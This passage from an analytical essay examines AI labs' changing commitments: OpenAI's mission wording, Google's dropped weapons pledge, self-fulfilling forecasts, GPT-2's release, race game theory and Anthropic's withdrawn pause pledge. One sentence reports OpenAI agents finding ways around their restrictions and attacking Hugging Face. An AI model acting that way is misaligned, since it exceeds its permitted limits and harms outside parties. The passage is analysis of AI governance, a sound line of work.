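| 2024 | OpenAI cuts the text to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

Critics focused on the removal of "safely" from OpenAI's mission. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability who first noticed the change, thought it would be hard to hold OpenAI's boards responsible for safety if their mission did not mention it. OpenAI said its words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal".

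OpenAI's removal of "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings is weaker evidence of eroding values than it looks. The word had been there for only two years, although earlier versions mentioned "safe" AI. OpenAI had already used the shorter wording in its 2018 charter, and the board used it when it fired Altman. But OpenAI (2025) overstated its consistency when it claimed in a court filing to have had "one mission" since 2015, because its first tax filings contained promises that it later dropped.

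Those promises have different histories. OpenAI's founders seem to have changed their view on openness deliberately, and suspiciously early. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote to Musk and others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. The founders were therefore planning to share less at about the time they were publicly promising to share more. Their public statement was misleading, rather than a sincere commitment that eroded later.

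Interest best explains why OpenAI dropped the line about financial return. In late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it became a more conventional company. OpenAI then needed to generate a financial return, so the old wording had become false. This is the clearest sign of Weber's paradox in the filings, since OpenAI had sought the money to pursue the mission.

A former employee offered a harsher reading in a declaration for Musk's lawsuit, saying that OpenAI had used its charter and mission "all along as a facade" (Fortune, 2025). If he was right, OpenAI's leaders never held the values they professed. But Sutskever gave up salary, which suggests that at least some of the founders were sincere. The lawsuit ended without settling the question.

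### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google decided not to renew the contract, and Sundar Pichai published a set of AI principles. In them Google promised not to pursue certain applications, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity.

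In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so it might have lost anyway.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. In a blog post, James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies should work with governments on AI that "supports national security". The revised principles require human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer rule out weapons.

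Russia invaded Ukraine during those seven years, and people who disliked weapons research in 2018 could reasonably have decided that democracies needed it. But a company that had carefully reconsidered its position might be expected to explain what was wrong with the old rule. Manyika and Hassabis did not discuss the weapons pledge, so readers had to compare the two versions to notice that it was gone.

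Google also had an interest in the change. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and that November Meta and Anthropic opened their models to American defence agencies. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Because $200 million is less than 0.1 per cent of Alphabet's annual revenue, good relations with Washington may have mattered more than the money.

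Weber's paradox does not fit, because keeping the pledge did not produce the wealth or pressure that ended it. It is also unclear whether Google's leaders held the value themselves, since they adopted the pledge within weeks of a staff revolt. They may only have wanted peace with their employees in 2018 and with the government in 2025. Emails from both years in which executives discussed whether building weapons was wrong, rather than how a ban would look, would be evidence against this cynical reading.

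### Checking a decision made on principle

Before acting on principle, people could write down what they expect to happen. OpenAI's directors could have estimated how likely Murati was to defend them, how many employees would leave and what Microsoft would do. Even a 20% chance of mass resignations would have been a reason to prepare a fuller explanation than the one they published.

Nobody seems to have tested this on boards, but in a related 1984 experiment Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave people with strong views on the death penalty evidence for and against it. Those told to be fair still became surer of their original view. This did not happen to those who had to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Telling principled people to be objective may therefore do little, but making them consider a specific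 alternative can help.

There is more direct evidence for having a standing opponent in the room. In 1990, Charles Schwenk combined earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised an expert's advice than when they had the advice alone. But in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups produced more solutions when a member really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. All four of OpenAI's directors wanted to remove Altman. They could not have consulted his friends without warning him, but they could have asked an experienced outsider, bound to secrecy, to argue the employees' side.

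A lab can also state in advance what would end a commitment. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw reported in 1992 that students who set a minimum target beforehand were less likely to keep backing a failing product. Founders who believe they must build at the frontier could likewise list the events that would show they were no longer serving their mission, such as an investor gaining a veto over safety decisions.

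OpenAI's charter shows how a commitment can fail when the company that made it also decides whether it applies. The charter promised to help a safer rival, and gave as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. In June 2025 Altman wrote that the takeoff towards superintelligence had started, and *The New Yorker* suggested that this was arguably the moment for OpenAI to stop competing. OpenAI kept competing. A company has a strong incentive to find that its rivals are not safe enough or not close enough, so somebody without a stake in the answer should make that judgement.

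Exit conditions also have a drawback when the commitment is a prohibition. Google's employees wanted a company that would not build weapons, and a promise to refrain until circumstances changed would have reassured them much less. A lab could instead commit to giving long public notice before withdrawing a prohibition. If Google had given a year's notice in February 2024, its staff and customers could have argued about the change before it took effect.

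## Predictions that change what they predict

Merton's fifth cause covers cases in which a public forecast changes the outcome, as he thought Marx's forecast of growing misery had done. If Google had announced a year ahead that it would drop its weapons pledge, its employees might have protested until it kept the pledge, and the announcement would have been wrong.

AI labs publish many forecasts about the dangers of their models, the progress of their rivals and how soon machines will outperform people. Regulators, investors and competitors hear these forecasts and can do a lot to make them come true or fail.

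### Prophecies that destroy or fulfil themselves

The Victorian logician John Venn argued in *Statistics as Applied to Human Action* that publishing a forecast of what people will do gives them a new motive, whereas publishing the Nautical Almanac has no effect on the planets. He was answering the hope that a science of human conduct might one day predict people as exactly as astronomers predict planets.

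Venn used the term "suicidal" prophecy for a forecast that proves false because it is announced. He argued that an observer may know exactly how people will react to an announcement, and may even tell a friend the outcome in private, but still be unable to announce it correctly. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, the people repent, and God spares them. If Jonah had announced that they would escape, they might not have repented.

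In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) described the reverse with an invented bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. They queue to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank can pay everyone at once. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in a way that makes the belief true. He added that the prophet will then cite the outcome as proof of having been right from the start.

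Under that definition, a prophecy is self-fulfilling only if it starts out false. If the bank had already been bankrupt, the rumour would have been an accurate report, though it might have hastened the end. People can easily confuse accurate predictions with self-fulfilling ones. Teachers' expectations of their pupils were for decades a favourite example of self-fulfilling prophecy, but later research found that these expectations mostly reflect how well pupils already do and have only a small or at best moderate effect of their own.

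### When a public forecast can come true

Jonah had only two announcements to choose from. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed that a forecaster who can publish a number often has a way out. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of the result. Let *p* be the published forecast and let the outcome depend on it, so that

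*y* = *f*(*p*)

The forecast comes true if the outcome it produces is the number published, which means

*p* = *f*(*p*)

Suppose a lab publishes the chance of a serious accident next year, and the warning prompts precautions that bring the real chance to 0.4 − 0.5*p*. (For forecasts above 0.8 the formula would go negative, so the risk there is simply zero.)

| Published forecast | Resulting risk |
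|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.267 | 0.267 |

Suppose a risk is 0.4 with no warning, and publishing a forecast of *p* prompts precautions that cut the risk by 0.5*p*. A lab that publishes 0.4 will be wrong because the risk falls to 0.2, and one that publishes 0.2 will be wrong because people take fewer precautions and the risk is 0.3. The only accurate forecast is the solution to *p* = 0.4 − 0.5*p*, which is 0.4 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.27.

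Such a number must exist if the real risk stays within the range of possible forecasts, here from 0 to 1, and changes without jumps as the forecast changes. The real risk cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so at some forecast from 0 to 1 the two must be equal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to drawing a line from the left side of a square to the right, which has to cross the diagonal unless the pencil leaves the paper.

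Labs can easily break the second condition because their safety frameworks use thresholds. Suppose a lab takes no extra precautions when the forecast risk is below 0.3, which leaves the actual risk at 0.4, and takes every precaution when the forecast is 0.3 or higher, which cuts the actual risk to 0.1. Every forecast below 0.3 is then too low and every other forecast is too high, so no forecast can be correct.

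Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that even then a forecaster can match outcomes on average by choosing forecasts partly at random. In this example, the lab could publish 0.29 about 65% of the time and 0.30 otherwise. The average forecast and the average risk would then both be about 0.29. Matching on average is little help to a lab with a few major releases a year. Perdomo also showed that forecasts can match outcomes on average while explaining none of the variation in them.

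Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster needs the whole formula to find it, including how far people will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) pointed out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If people respond only half as strongly to the lab's warning, the risk becomes 0.4 − 0.25*p* and the correct forecast rises from 0.27 to 0.32. But Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986) still held in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct alternative.

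A forecast that comes true may also be the wrong one to publish. In the accident example, the correct forecast leaves a risk of 0.27, while an incorrect forecast of 0.4 leaves a risk of only 0.2. A lab that published 0.8 would reduce the risk to zero, until people noticed that its forecasts were always too high and stopped believing them. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) starts from the principle that experts should not use forecasts to manipulate the world. A good practical reason for this principle is that warnings work only while people trust them.

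### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version, warning that people could use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam and abuse. OpenAI released a small version immediately and larger ones over the next nine months. Its researchers, quoted by VentureBeat, said the delay allowed time to analyse the risks and apply what they learned from smaller models to larger ones. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, also describes partnerships with outside researchers.

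In August, OpenAI still thought that misuse of the second-largest version or a partner's findings might change its plans. It released the full model in November and wrote that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far".

No wave of GPT-2 spam or propaganda is known to have followed once anybody could download the full model. This is evidence against reading the warning as a self-defeating prediction, in which OpenAI prevented the harm by acting on the warning. Two students at Brown University had already published their own copy of the full model in August, after training it with about $50,000 worth of computing.

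Someone who wanted to misuse GPT-2 did not need the full version. That October Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used GPT-2 to write 1,001 public comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. He submitted them to a government website as an experiment and later withdrew them. A dishonest campaigner could have done the same. OpenAI was therefore right that the technology could be misused, but delaying the full version cannot be what stopped people from misusing the versions already public.

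The delay may have helped indirectly, by giving researchers nine months to work on detecting machine-written text. But OpenAI found that text from larger models was harder to detect, so better detection is unlikely to explain why the full model caused so little trouble.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, later offered a different explanation. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. By 2024 a person could train a similar model for about $20, and far more capable ones were freely available. Clark's explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that the prediction defeated itself. OpenAI made an error of inference about when the harm would arrive.

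OpenAI also had a purpose that did not depend on the forecast. Clark told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that AI researchers would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. The Allen Institute for AI also staged the release of its model, Grover, although its chief executive, Oren Etzioni, questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". If GPT-2 was a false alarm, people who remember it may react less to the next warning, though nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

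### Warnings that attracted founders and money

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since the early 2000s that AI much smarter than people could kill everyone. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funded, and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman was right, Yudkowsky's warnings about powerful AI helped bring it about.

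A short post about a critic is weak evidence, but other accounts support parts of it. According to Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, attended the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel, who put money into the company. They were already looking for a backer and might have found another without Yudkowsky, but few investors took AGI seriously then. The summit also attracted people excited about AI, and Thiel may have been drawn more by AI's promise than by the warnings about it.

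The evidence about OpenAI is stronger because much of it dates from before the company existed. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He recommended *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Musk had also praised. Three months later Altman emailed Musk to propose that someone other than Google build AI first. Both men had other motives, and Altman was clearly ambitious, but without the warnings it is hard to explain why they started a nonprofit AI lab in 2015.

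The evidence that the warnings brought powerful AI closer is much weaker. Interest in neural networks surged after 2012, when one won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google soon paid a reported $44 million for the three-person company behind it. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design underlying today's chatbots, in 2017. None of this depended on a fear of extinction. Without the warnings, other companies would probably have built similar systems, though perhaps some years later. Google already had its own chatbot before ChatGPT appeared, but was reluctant to release it.

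This would not be a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's strict sense, which requires a belief that starts out false. If powerful AI was coming anyway, Yudkowsky was right from the start that people would build it, and at most he hastened it. His forecast of extinction has not come true. His warnings also inspired much of the research on making AI safe, so their overall effect on the danger is uncertain.

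### Forecasts of a race

Merton gave the example of two countries that believe war between them is inevitable. Each sees the other's defensive preparations as aggression and adds to its own, until the expected war breaks out. A partial example comes from the late 1950s, when American officials forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. By 1961 the Soviet Union had only a handful, but the United States had expanded its own missile programme in the meantime. The Soviet Union later built hundreds, though it also had other reasons to do so.

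Whether a forecast of an AI race works this way depends on how the labs respond to each other. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Drivers avoiding a predicted traffic jam are hermits, and their reaction tends to falsify the prediction. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, as are labs that speed up because they expect their rivals to.

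*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* gives a formula for outcomes that drift towards a forecast:

new probability = *α* × forecast + (1 − *α*) × original probability

The number *α* measures how strongly people follow the forecast. If a race had a 20% chance of happening and experts forecast 60%, an *α* of 0.5 would raise the chance to 40%. If *α* is 1, the chance always becomes whatever was forecast, even if the forecast was baseless. Nobody has measured *α* for AI labs.

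The founding of OpenAI is again the best-documented case. Its founders feared that Google would reach AGI with no serious competitor, so they created one. This helped make their forecast wrong, but it also gave Google a rival to race against. Seven years later, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT prompted Google's "code red".

The effect of a later forecast is harder to judge. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. An investor who believed this had a reason to invest quickly, whether or not it was true. But investors had already seen from ChatGPT how popular a chatbot could be, and a company asking for billions of dollars has an interest in making investment sound urgent. Investors would probably have provided most of that money without the forecast.

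Jacob Coxon says researchers carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. This suggests that such expectations help to keep a race going, though they may also be accurate. To show that forecasts caused the race, someone would need evidence of a lab that sped up after hearing, wrongly, that a rival planned to.

### Leaders' warnings in court

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced AI models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

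The labs' leaders had made many statements that opponents could quote. In May 2023, for example, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Such statements are especially useful to opponents in court, because a company can hardly dismiss its own chief executive as an alarmist.

Some lawsuit was likely even without the warnings. Public Citizen had been challenging OpenAI's corporate structure for years, and the incidents of summer 2026 gave critics new material. But a suit asking for a complete halt would have been harder to bring, because the plaintiffs would have had to rely on outside experts, whom the companies could dispute. The link between the warnings and this suit is therefore strong, but the suit's effect on AI development is still unknown.

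If a court did order a halt and no catastrophe followed, the warnings would have prevented what they predicted, as warnings are meant to. The leaders had asked for government action, so they can't have been surprised that people took them seriously. They may not have expected private groups to use the warnings to try to stop their companies' work, but nothing published shows whether their lawyers had raised the possibility.

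A more worrying consequence is that executives may now say less. In September, chatbot subscribers had already sued four companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement between competitors. A cautious lawyer could now advise a chief executive not to talk about the danger or the remedy. The public would then lose warnings from some of the people best placed to give them.

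### Conditional, explained and sealed forecasts

Venn noted that Jonah could have avoided his difficulty by predicting that the city would fall unless its people repented. A lab can also make its forecast conditional, giving a 40% risk of an accident if nobody takes extra precautions and a 20% risk if other labs adopt a particular safeguard. The Bank of England similarly publishes inflation forecasts that assume a stated path for interest rates. However, only one of the lab's conditions will occur, so nobody can check the other half of the forecast directly. Newspapers may also report the 40% risk without its condition.

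Alternatively, the lab could publish the 27% that it expects to come true and explain that this figure already allows for people's reaction. Outsiders could then see whether a forecast was low because the danger was small or because the lab was counting on others to deal with it. The expected reaction may not happen. Anthropic hoped its capability thresholds would create consensus about AI's dangers, but they largely did not. If a lab has stated the reaction it expects, though, people can at least find out which part of the forecast was wrong.

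A third option is to seal the forecast. The lab publishes a digital fingerprint of the document and releases the text on a fixed date, so that anyone can then check the text against the fingerprint. A sealed forecast cannot influence the people it concerns, so it fairly tests how well the lab's staff forecast. The lab would have to register every forecast it seals, because otherwise it could seal ten contradictory ones and open only the one that came true.

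Keeping a forecast secret can do harm. In the accident example, a sealed forecast of 0.4 would prove correct only because nobody had heard it. Publishing it would have halved the risk, so in 100 similar cases secrecy would lead to about 20 extra accidents. Hugging Face could not prepare for an attack by OpenAI's agents partly because nobody had told it that such agents were finding ways around their restrictions. Secrecy also gives insiders an advantage, since they could act on a forecast of a sudden advance in AI months before regulators or the public knew of it.

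Labs should therefore publish warnings of harm, even if they look wrong later, and seal only forecasts that would mainly encourage rivals to hurry. Some forecasts would both warn of harm and encourage rivals. If a lab predicted that models will soon be able to break into most companies' systems, defenders could prepare, but competitors would learn what is possible. The lab could give the details to defenders first, as companies already do with newly discovered software flaws, though the more people it tells, the sooner the forecast will leak.

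Better forecasting would have done little for the Last National Bank, because once others were running, even a depositor who knew it was sound had reason to join the queue. Merton thought the remedy for such cases was to change the institutions. An average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, rising to 2,276 around the crash of 1929. The figure fell to 28 in the twelve years after the government introduced deposit insurance and other banking reforms. Depositors no longer had to guess what others would do, because they would get their money back either way. Labs that expect a race would need a similar assurance that a company can slow down without losing its place to a rival.

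## Competition between labs and Anthropic's withdrawn pause commitment

In Merton's example of the Last National Bank, each depositor who joins the run makes a sensible choice, but together they ruin a sound bank. His 1936 list of causes leaves out such results because he limited it mainly to isolated acts.

AI labs face a similar difficulty when they decide whether to slow down, because each has to guess what its rivals will do. In February 2026, Anthropic gave this difficulty as its main reason for withdrawing its commitment to pause. The withdrawal is the most fully documented reversal by a frontier lab.

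### Sensible choices that add up badly

The French sociologist Raymond Boudon studied how sensible individual choices can add up to a result that nobody wanted. He called such results effects of aggregation, and one of his main examples was education. Suppose 100 school-leavers compete for 20 good jobs, and employers prefer whoever has studied longest. Each student gains by staying on for another year if the others leave. If all 100 stay on, there are still only 20 good jobs, and everyone has spent an extra year studying without improving their chances. Even a student who foresees this has to stay on, because employers would otherwise prefer the students who did.

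Ignorance and error shrink as people learn more, but the combined effect of separate choices can persist even when everyone understands it. Unlike de Zwart's thousands of households, the handful of frontier labs can foresee the combined effect of their choices, and their staff have described it in public. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

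### Two small games

In this example, two labs each decide whether to pause or continue. The numbers below show how good each result is for one lab, counting everything its leaders care about, including safety.

| This lab's choice | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Continue, first game | 4 | 2 |
| Continue, second game | 2.5 | 2 |

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, a lab gets 4 by continuing instead of 3 by pausing, and if the rival continues, the lab gets 2 instead of 0. Both labs therefore continue and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused.

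In the second game, getting ahead alone is worth only 2.5, perhaps because the leaders think a reckless lead is dangerous for them too. A lab that expects its rival to pause will now pause as well. But it will still continue if it expects the rival to continue, so the labs can end up with 2 each simply because neither trusts the other. (This game is known as the stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau about hunters who must decide whether to rely on each other.)

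In the second game, a lab should pause only if it is confident that its rival will too. If *q* is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 3*q* on average and continuing is worth 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so pausing is better only if *q* is above 80%. That threshold is harder to reach with several rivals, because any one of them could spoil the pause. If each of four rivals is 95% likely to pause, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is about 81%. With a fifth such rival, the chance falls to about 77%, and continuing becomes the better choice.

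Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the first game. Sam Altman told reporters that month that pacing AI development was "in everyone's interest". His remark fits either game, because both labs prefer 3 to 2 in each. Telling the games apart would require knowing what a lab would do if it were certain its rivals had stopped.

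### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 Oxford technical report by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a more detailed model in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of precaution from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its level of precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precaution is also the probability that its AI is safe, so a winner at 0.7 causes a disaster 30% of the time. A disaster is equally bad for every team.

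The result also depends on what the model calls enmity, which is how much a team minds a rival winning safely. It runs from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. If all the teams know each other's skill, the leading team can take precautions only up to the point where the second team would rather cut its own and overtake. That point is

precautions = lead ÷ enmity

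with a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2. If enmity is 0.25, it takes precautions of 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If enmity is 1, it takes precautions of only 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Nobody in the second case is more careless by nature than in the first. They mind losing more.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams to the race and increasing the enmity between them can both make it more dangerous, especially when skill matters less than willingness to take risks. To their surprise, they also found that teams take more risk the more they know about each other's skill, and even about their own, since a team that knows it is slightly behind knows exactly what it could gain by taking less care over safety.

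The model assumes that the first team to finish takes everything, that the race happens once and that every precaution slows a team down. Real labs release models every few months and often catch up with each other, and some safety research has made their products more useful. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate the actual danger. The finding about information still matters for disclosure rules, since reports on how capable a lab's secret models are could make its rivals hurry. Reports on precautions could instead help labs pause, because in the second game above, a lab will pause only if it has good evidence that its rival is pausing too.

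### What Anthropic promised, and how the promise changed

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. It allowed one narrow exception, which it later widened, for an extreme emergency in which a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe.

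| Date | Version | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | It might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | It dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | It withdrew the commitment to pause whatever its rivals did |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | It made explicit that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit |
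| July 2026 | 3.4 | It kept the reasoning of version 3.0 and still refused to commit alone to its strictest recommendations |

In May 2025, Anthropic still introduced the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI point out that the 2024 exception had already made the commitment conditional in principle. But the exception was in a footnote, and most readers based their understanding of the policy on its opening sentence.

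In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept the protections it already had. The tougher measures, such as security strong enough to keep government-backed hackers from stealing a model, became recommendations for everyone. Anthropic also promised regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals it described as "not hard commitments".

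What remains of the pause commitment is in a one-page appendix. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can make that case and Anthropic can't yet match them. "Highly capable" means roughly that the model could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of a large team of top researchers in a field such as weapons or AI.

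### What the company had expected

Anthropic published an assessment of the old policy together with the new one. In 2023, the company had hoped that a firm rule would force its staff to build safeguards in time. It had expected other companies to copy the policy, in what it calls a "race to the top". It had planned to use evidence that a model had crossed a capability threshold to persuade companies and governments that the danger was real. It had also hoped that by the time models needed protections too costly for one company, governments would be helping to provide them.

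The first two hopes largely came true. Staff developed filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic began applying its stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy, and lawmakers later drew on the idea.

The thresholds, however, turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than Anthropic had anticipated. Its models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe. But passing these tests is weak evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Because it was unsure, Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards,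 but its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking anyone else to do the same.

Governments moved slowly, and American politicians became more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety. The next set of protections also looked impossible for Anthropic to achieve alone. It cited a RAND report which concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

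Anthropic's central argument was that the danger depends on the whole industry. It wrote that if it paused while careless rivals carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected to face this situation, which it said "has not yet arisen".

### Testing the reversal

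Anthropic first decided to make the promise and later decided to withdraw it, and both decisions need examining. Its 2026 account of what it had wanted in 2023 is probably honest, although an account written so much later would normally be suspect, because Anthropic had already written in October 2024 that its goal was to offer an example from which other companies might draw inspiration.

Anthropic also had specific warnings. One came from a critic in an online discussion, who thought the company had not made clear when it would pause. Evan Hubinger, defending the first version of the policy, dismissed the criticism. The warning with the clearest date is Anthropic's own exception of October 2024, which describes almost exactly the situation the company later gave as its reason for withdrawing the commitment: a rival going ahead without equivalent safeguards. By then at the latest, somebody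 at Anthropic had foreseen that competition could make the promise hard to keep. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, has said that staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, so the change was not a sudden response to one launch or deal.

Ignorance explains why the thresholds persuaded no one, since nobody in 2023 had tested a model like those of 2026. But Anthropic knew by October 2024 that the science of evaluation was too immature for precise safety margins, and it left its pause commitment in place for another 16 months. It had also shown that it could act under doubt, by treating a threshold as crossed when it wasn't sure. Clearer tests would have helped it argue for regulation, but they would also have made a costly pause more likely, because the company could no longer have said that it wasn't sure.

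The ambiguity also mattered because, as Williams and Freund explain, a policy that punishes a company for declaring a threshold crossed gives it a reason not to declare it. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 then replaced that threshold with a higher one. This doesn't prove bad faith, given how long the drafts had existed, but the old rule was clearly close to becoming burdensome.

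Anthropic made an error of inference when it forecast that visible danger would lead governments to act, which did not happen for more than two years. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, conceded that "we misjudged what the environment would look like at this point". Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares legislatures to Treebeard, the giant talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A careful outsider might have made the same comparison in 2023, but the mistake was easy to make because political interest in AI safety was higher that year than ever before.

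Anthropic may then have erred in the opposite direction, because political conditions for a pause were improving soon after it had concluded that they were too poor to rely on. In April 2026, less than two months after the withdrawal, Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and the Trump administration took on what Axios calls an "unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper". The staff statement followed three months later.

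Commercial interest surely made a pause unattractive. Merton's third cause still fits badly, because the company discussed the further consequences at length. It said that it might go ahead with models whose risks the industry as a whole had not contained. In de Zwart's terms, a higher chance of such releases is a permitted outcome of version 3.0. Outsiders have no record of how much weight the company gave to revenue and investment, and they can't infer it from the published arguments, because a company that dropped a safety promise purely for money could have made the same ones.

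All of Anthropic's reasons reflect a belief that it has to stay at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that the company would otherwise "most likely lose relevance". This belief looks like an example of Merton's fourth cause, basic values, though the company defends it by its consequences, and Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The journalist Garrison Lovely doubts that anything would change the company's mind. He argued that a company which believes its own presence improves the race will never be able to drop out. Merton's fourth cause fits the critics of the change better. One commentator noticed that they tended to talk about duty and broken promises, while its defenders talked about results.

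The promise was also a public prediction of what Anthropic would do, meant to influence its rivals. They copied the framework, which took little effort, but the threat of a pause, which would have required sacrifice, did not bring the wider action Anthropic had hoped for. Whether such a pledge can work depends on which game the labs are playing. A credible promise to pause makes the rival want to pause too in the second game, but in the first the rival learns that it can safely continue and get a payoff of 4.

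Anthropic's stated reason for withdrawing the promise would have disappeared if governments had imposed similar limits on every lab, or if its rivals had made equally strong promises and kept them. Competition and the mistaken forecast therefore seem to have mattered most. But blaming competition also flatters Anthropic, because it puts the cause outside the company, so that explanation needs stronger evidence than Anthropic's own word.

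### Which game Anthropic thought it was in

In 2023 Anthropic acted as though it were in the second game, going first in the hope that others would follow. In 2026 it described a "collective action problem", and Kaplan told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Those statements fit the prisoner's dilemma, but in the appendix to version 3.0 Anthropic promises to match its competitors' precautions if all of them are careful. A lab in the prisoner's dilemma would use their caution to get ahead. So Anthropic still claimed to be in the second game, and to have lost confidence in the other players.

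The company's demand for "strong evidence" about all relevant competitors fits this reading, since a lab in the second game needs to be more than 80% sure. But a company that would cheat its rivals would also prefer to say that it can't trust them.

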